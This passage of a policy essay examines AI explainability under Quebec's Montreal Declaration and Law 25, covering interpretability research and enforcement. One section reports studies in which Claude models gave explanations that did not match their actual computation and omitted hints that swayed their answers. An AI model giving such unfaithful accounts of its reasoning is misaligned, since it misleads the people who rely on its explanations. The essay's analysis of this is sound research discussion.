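In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) argues that an accurate model does not guarantee accurate decisions if a human makes the final choice. He is answering a common defence of opaque AI, that accuracy is what matters. He cites an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5 percent of the time without help and 53.9 percent with advice from an AI that was right 86 percent of the time. When they disagreed with the AI, they usually kept their own answer. People also often rely on AI too much. In a study of 181 professional recruiters, those with a more accurate AI assistant did worse than those with a less accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort.

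These results show that accuracy is not enough, but they do not show that explanations would solve the problem. Buijsman admits that the usual explanation tools have done little to improve people's use of AI, and he relies on a few studies of explanations designed for the task, which had more promising results. His argument that people need explanations to contest decisions is stronger. An applicant who sees her data can correct a wrong income figure, but she cannot challenge the reasoning that led from that figure to a refusal unless someone explains it to her. Those who run the system also need to know why it went wrong to prevent the same mistake.

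Buijsman accepts the use of opaque models for important decisions as long as a human can explain the final decision without referring to the model's hidden workings. In one of his examples, an AI system suggests which tests a doctor should run on a patient who may have sepsis. The doctor then makes the diagnosis from the test results and can use them to explain it. In another, a health insurer's model automatically approves claims with high scores. An employee assesses the rest without AI assistance, so anyone whose claim is rejected can get reasons from the person who rejected it.

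A benefits agency could copy the insurer. The caseworker's reasons would then be the ones that led to the refusal, as the glossary requires, and a tribunal could assess them on their merits, as Babic and colleagues want. This would satisfy clause 5.2 much better than a justification someone wrote for the model afterwards. It might still breach clause 5.1, because an automatic approval is also a decision that affects someone's life, and the system's creators might not understand how the model made it.

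The insurer's method also depends on successful claimants rarely complaining. It would not work for Tom, because giving a kidney to one patient means withholding it from another. An agency with a fixed budget has the same problem. Even with unlimited funds, applicants the model does not approve wait longer and may reasonably ask why.

None of these arguments settles how much an organisation must disclose or who should enforce disclosure. Maclure and Morin-Martel (2025), in *AI Ethics' Institutional Turn*, contend that non-binding codes of AI ethics seem to have done little to improve practice. They would prioritise designing organisations' decision procedures over teaching principles to individual practitioners, and they argue that binding law is needed both to motivate organisations and to give abstract principles a definite meaning. Their argument for binding law also applies to the Declaration,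 because it is not binding and a refused applicant cannot enforce it.

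## Can present AI systems and Quebec's institutions meet the demand?

An organisation can satisfy clause 5.1 today by choosing a simple model, such as the benefit formula in the earlier example. Large neural networks are much harder to understand. The language models behind chatbots, for example, contain billions of numbers learned from huge amounts of text. Researchers in a field called interpretability try to work out what those numbers do.

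In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models. They built a second network that imitates the model but has parts that more often correspond to recognisable ideas, such as Texas. They traced how these parts influenced one another in producing an answer, then checked the trace by altering the matching activity in the original model. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the trace included Texas as an intermediate step. When they replaced the model's activity for Texas with its activity for California, it answered Sacramento instead of Austin.

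This is a real explanation of one answer. But the researchers report that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even their successes captured a small fraction of what goes on in the model. They work for the company that made the model, so they are the kind of people clause 5.1 refers to. The study dates from early 2025 and newer tools may explain more, but to meet the glossary's definition of intelligibility, they would have to explain the model's processes in general, not just selected answers.

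### Why a fluent explanation may be wrong

A language model will give reasons for any answer in plain words, but the same study shows why this isn't enough to satisfy clause 5.2. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku used two processes in parallel, one that estimated the sum and one that found its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, it instead described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

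Training probably accounts for the mismatch. The model learned to write explanations from texts in which people explain arithmetic, but it developed its own way of adding because that way produced correct answers. Training did not specifically reward it for making the explanation match the calculation.

Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, measured the problem in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They tested models that write out their reasoning before answering, giving each one multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had probably influenced it, and the team checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of these cases and the Chinese model DeepSeek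 R1 in 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so readers cannot take length as a sign of honesty.

The experiment shows that a detailed argument can omit the factor that changed the answer. A letter refusing a benefit, for example, might not mention that the applicant's postcode affected the decision. These figures do not mean that models misdescribe their reasons most of the time in ordinary use. The hints were artificial, and companies have since replaced both models.

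An agency can get better evidence by testing the model that made the decision. In the benefit example, it could run the application again without the income gap, then without the deduction for short residence, and find that either change alone turns the refusal into an approval. This method doesn't rely on the model's description of itself, but it becomes much harder when a model has thousands of inputs that affect one another.

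### What Law 25 requires

The accuracy of such explanations also matters legally in Quebec. Law 25, which the province's National Assembly passed in 2021 as Bill 64, amended two privacy statutes, one for public bodies and one for private enterprises. People can now ask both for the reasons behind certain automated decisions. The duty to provide them is in section 12.1 of the private-sector statute, LégisQuébec's *Act respecting the protection of personal information in the private sector* (1993), and section 65.2 of its public-sector counterpart. It took effect for public bodies on 22 September 2023, according to Gouvernement du Québec's short guide for officials, *Décision fondée exclusivement sur un traitement automatisé de renseignements personnels*. Fasken's *Act respecting the protection of personal information in the private sector annotated* gives the same date for enterprises.

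The duties overlap with clauses 5.2 and 5.8 of the Declaration but have a narrower trigger:

| | Clauses 5.2 and 5.8 | Law 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | AI decisions that affect life, quality of life or reputation (5.2), or a user of a service (5.8) | Decisions based exclusively on automated processing of personal information |
| Notice | Users of a service should know that an AI system decided | The organisation must tell the person, at the latest when it informs her of the decision |
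| Explanation | The most important factors and parameters, as in a human justification | On request, the personal information used, the reasons, and the principal factors and parameters |
| Language | Understandable to users and affected people | No specific requirement |
| Remedy | None | Correction of the information, and a chance to put one's case to an employee who can review the decision |

The right to address an employee goes beyond the fifth principle and is the kind of institutional safeguard that Maclure favours. The refused applicant could have her income record corrected and argue that the agency should reconsider. The statutes also require disclosure of the factors that "led to" the decision. An agency that cited her income when the model had relied on her postcode would not comply, even if the income rule were sensible. Having a language model write the reasons would therefore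 be risky unless they were checked against the system that made the decision.

The original *Bill 64* required a public body to inform the person at or before the time of the decision. Legislators changed this in committee, and under the final rule the body can wait until it announces the result, so the applicant may have no chance to object in advance. Clause 5.8 would not have given her that chance either, since it covers decisions an AI system has already made.

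The law is weaker on plain language. Section 8 of the private-sector statute requires "clear and simple language" when an enterprise explains why it is collecting personal information, but section 12.1 does not require it for the reasons behind a decision. In its guide, the government does tell public bodies that the information should enable the person to understand the decision.

### Did the Declaration influence the law?

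The Declaration and the law both use the phrase "factors and parameters", which is distinctive enough to suggest a connection. The Declaration's drafters certainly hoped for some legal influence. Its introduction allows its ethical principles to be interpreted in legal terms. In *Responsible AI*, McGill law professor Raso (2024) quotes Yoshua Bengio's hope that the principles would form the basis of new rules and laws. She adds that the office of Quebec's chief scientist has promoted and even relied on the Declaration.

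But section 12.1 and the government's guide do not mention the Declaration. The European Union's data protection regulation, which took effect in May 2018, has special rules for decisions based solely on automated processing, and Voarino and colleagues noted that year that it was already having effects outside Europe. The Declaration's clauses are not limited to fully automated decisions, so that limit in Law 25 more probably follows the European model. The words about factors and parameters may come from the Declaration, but drafting notes or committee debates that cite it would be much stronger evidence than similar wording.

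### Partly automated decisions and access to code

The word "exclusively" in section 65.2 leaves out many decisions in which AI plays a large part. According to the Gouvernement du Québec, the section does not apply if a human intervention has a real effect on the decision. A caseworker who approves every refusal without opening the file probably has no such effect, so the agency should still have its duties under the section. If she reads the file and gives some weight to the model's score, section 65.2 does not apply, and the applicant has no right under it to learn that a model was involved.

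This is awkward for the Declaration because clause 9.2 reserves the final decision on such matters for a human being. An agency that follows 9.2 conscientiously will often escape Law 25's duty to explain. The caseworker may still owe reasons under other rules, and her reasons may be better than an explanation of the model's output. But if the score shaped her view of the applicant, her reasons alone are incomplete. Another provision of the private-sector statute helps a little by requiring an enterprise to warn people before it collects their information with technology that can profile them, for instance by assessing their finances or work performance. The warning does not have to explain any decision.

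The provisions on automated decisions also don't give anyone access to code. A citizen could try to request it as a document from a public body, but the access rules protect suppliers' trade secrets unless the supplier consents to disclosure. The Commission d'accès à l'information, Quebec's privacy and access regulator, reports in *Transparence et vie privée* (2026) that several access officers refuse such requests without contacting the supplier. Ministries took more than 30 days to answer 27 percent of all access requests in 2024–25. The regulator wants public bodies to be required to consult suppliers and to disclose documents where the public interest clearly outweighs the harm. Even with these reforms, citizens would have to request the code and argue their case, whereas clause 5.5 makes it public unless there is a serious danger.

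### Quebec's principles for public bodies

Public bodies in Quebec must also follow AI principles that cover more than fully automated decisions. The Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique lists twelve principles in its *Énoncé de principes pour une utilisation responsable de l’intelligence artificielle* (2025), which is the annex to a ministerial order of 3 December 2025 and replaces a June 2024 version. The principles apply even when a body buys its systems from a supplier.

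The principles have limited legal force. The order gives them official standing, and the text requires public bodies to apply them in proportion to each system's risks and benefits. But the ministry describes them as guidance on managing information resources, and the document includes no penalties and no procedure for citizens to complain. A refused applicant could cite the principles in a dispute but would have to seek a remedy elsewhere.

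The transparency principle requires public bodies to inform citizens and businesses clearly when they use AI. They might do this with a visual sign on an online service or on a message that AI helped to write. This requirement covers much of clauses 5.8 and 5.9, and applies whether or not a human took part in the decision.

Under the explainability principle, public bodies must give people a clear and unambiguous explanation of decisions, predictions or actions that concern them. Including predictions matters because a risk score may influence a caseworker long before anyone makes a decision. The ministry suggests describing how a person could change the inputs to get the result she wants. The refused applicant would then learn that a corrected income record would be enough, which is what she needs to know, but she would not learn why the agency counts residence.

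The ministry also recommends open models, arguing that they let stakeholders verify the criteria behind a result. That claim is too optimistic for large neural networks. Access to a model's weights lets outsiders run tests on it, but the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that even the model's developers can explain only some of its answers.

### Enforcement

Organisations have had little reason to fear financial penalties so far. The Commission d’accès à l’information (2026) stated in a letter of 9 January that it had not imposed any monetary penalties. It had received 518 reports of confidentiality incidents between 1 January and 10 December 2025. The letter was a reply to a question about data breaches, so it is only indirect evidence on automated decisions. It does not show that organisations ignore requests for the reasons behind those decisions, or that people make many such requests.

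The regulator can also order an organisation to change its practices. In September 2024, according to Mondaq's *Company ordered to cease using facial recognition technology*, it ordered the printing company Transcontinental to stop using facial recognition to control access to its premises and to destroy the biometric data it had collected. The case concerned data collection rather than an inadequate explanation, but it shows that the regulator can stop a company from using a system without fining it.

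### Public debate and control

Citizens' deliberation about public systems, the subject of clause 5.6, needs institutions to organise it. The first recommendation in the 2018 report by Voarino and colleagues was an independent body to monitor AI, do research and consult the public. It would survey citizens, run further workshops like those of 2018, and turn the results into detailed proposals for politicians. It would also publish evaluations of public algorithms every two years, focusing particularly on their combined effects on the same people. Besides the audits and certificates described earlier, the report proposed an online platform where anyone could flag a system they suspected of malfunctioning.

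Quebec has carried out the research part most fully. Its public research funds support Obvia, an observatory on the societal effects of AI and digital technology. Obvia began work in 2019 and brings together researchers from many institutions, but it cannot audit or certify a ministry's software. The ministry's principles give examples of how a public body can justify its own compliance, which is a much weaker check than the compulsory certification the report called for.

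Quebec has also consulted the public on AI policy as a whole. In 2023 the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, an advisory body, led a collective reflection on AI at the government's request. It consulted experts, invited public contributions and held a forum, and its report *Prêt pour l'IA* (2024) recommended a framework law. But under clause 5.6 citizens should also be able to discuss a particular system, such as the benefits model. The ministry comes closest to this when it suggests involving people affected by the digital divide in designing AI systems, but it offers this as an example of good practice rather than a right, and the purpose is to make services accessible.

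Quebec is not unusual in this respect. *Exploring Democratic AI Governance* (2025) compares how AI legislation in the European Union, Brazil and Canada provides for cooperation among organised groups, citizen participation and deliberation. All three jurisdictions encourage cooperation, for example through self-regulation and bodies that bring together different stakeholders. None has strong and explicit mechanisms for citizens to participate and deliberate, although Brazil's bill has promising provisions on individual rights and participation. The study recommends permanent forums where people can influence policy, so a consultation that ends when the text is finished, like that of 2018, would not be enough.

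### Raso's criticism of the Declaration

Raso thinks the Declaration itself is part of the difficulty. She notes that it requires decisions to be justifiable, not merely explainable, and compares this to a principle of Canadian administrative law. But the Declaration has none of the licences, complaints procedures and penalties that regulated professions such as law and engineering use to back up their broad principles. She also argues that it relies on two misleading contrasts, which affect how governments understand the systems they use.

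One distinction is between artificial and natural intelligence. The preamble describes autonomous systems that perform tasks people once thought only natural intelligence could do, such as processing large quantities of information. Raso objects that people have always relied on records, instruments and institutions to do this, just as computers depend on people to design them and label their data. Software, databases, officials and rules likewise jointly produce a benefit refusal. If we ask only whether the AI system's decision was justifiable, we may overlook an error that began in another agency's database.

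The other contrast is between future and present effects. Raso argues that the Declaration treats AI and its harms as future problems, although governments were already using algorithms in ways that harmed vulnerable people. She argues that this allowed the drafters to avoid asking whether some technologies should be illegal. She attributes this focus on the future partly to the consultations, which dealt with hypothetical problems, and partly to the drafting team, which lacked experts in fields such as disability studies and race studies. The workshop stories, all set in 2025, support her point about the consultations.

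The Declaration's text answers some of this fairly well. Raso claims that hierarchies of race, gender and immigration status "appear perfectly acceptable" under it, because clause 6.2 opposes only domination based on power, wealth or knowledge. But clause 6.1, in the French text from Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable, bars AI systems from creating, reinforcing or reproducing discrimination based on social, sexual, ethnic, cultural or religious differences, among others. A system can only reproduce discrimination that already exists, so the clause covers the past as well as the future. Clause 7.4 warns against fixing people's identities by processing data about their past activities. The preamble also calls governing society by algorithm an old dream.

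The clauses also do not consistently separate machines from people. Clause 4.2 requires developers to aim for systems that collaborate with humans on complex tasks. Clause 6.4 requires decent working conditions at every stage of a system's life, from mining raw materials to processing data. The evaluations proposed in 2018 would examine the combined effects of several public algorithms, which is also close to what Raso wants.

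Her criticism is stronger on responsibility. She would give specific duties to specific people, such as those who build a database or train front-line staff, and would invite critics to contest the principles during drafting. The Declaration often leaves such duties unassigned. For example, clause 5.4 requires someone to report errors but doesn't specify who. Quebec's statutes assign at least one duty more definitely. Under section 72 of the public-sector statute, as published by LégisQuébec, a public body must keep the personal information it uses accurate, complete and up to date. If the applicant's income record is wrong, the agency is at fault even if its model worked correctly.
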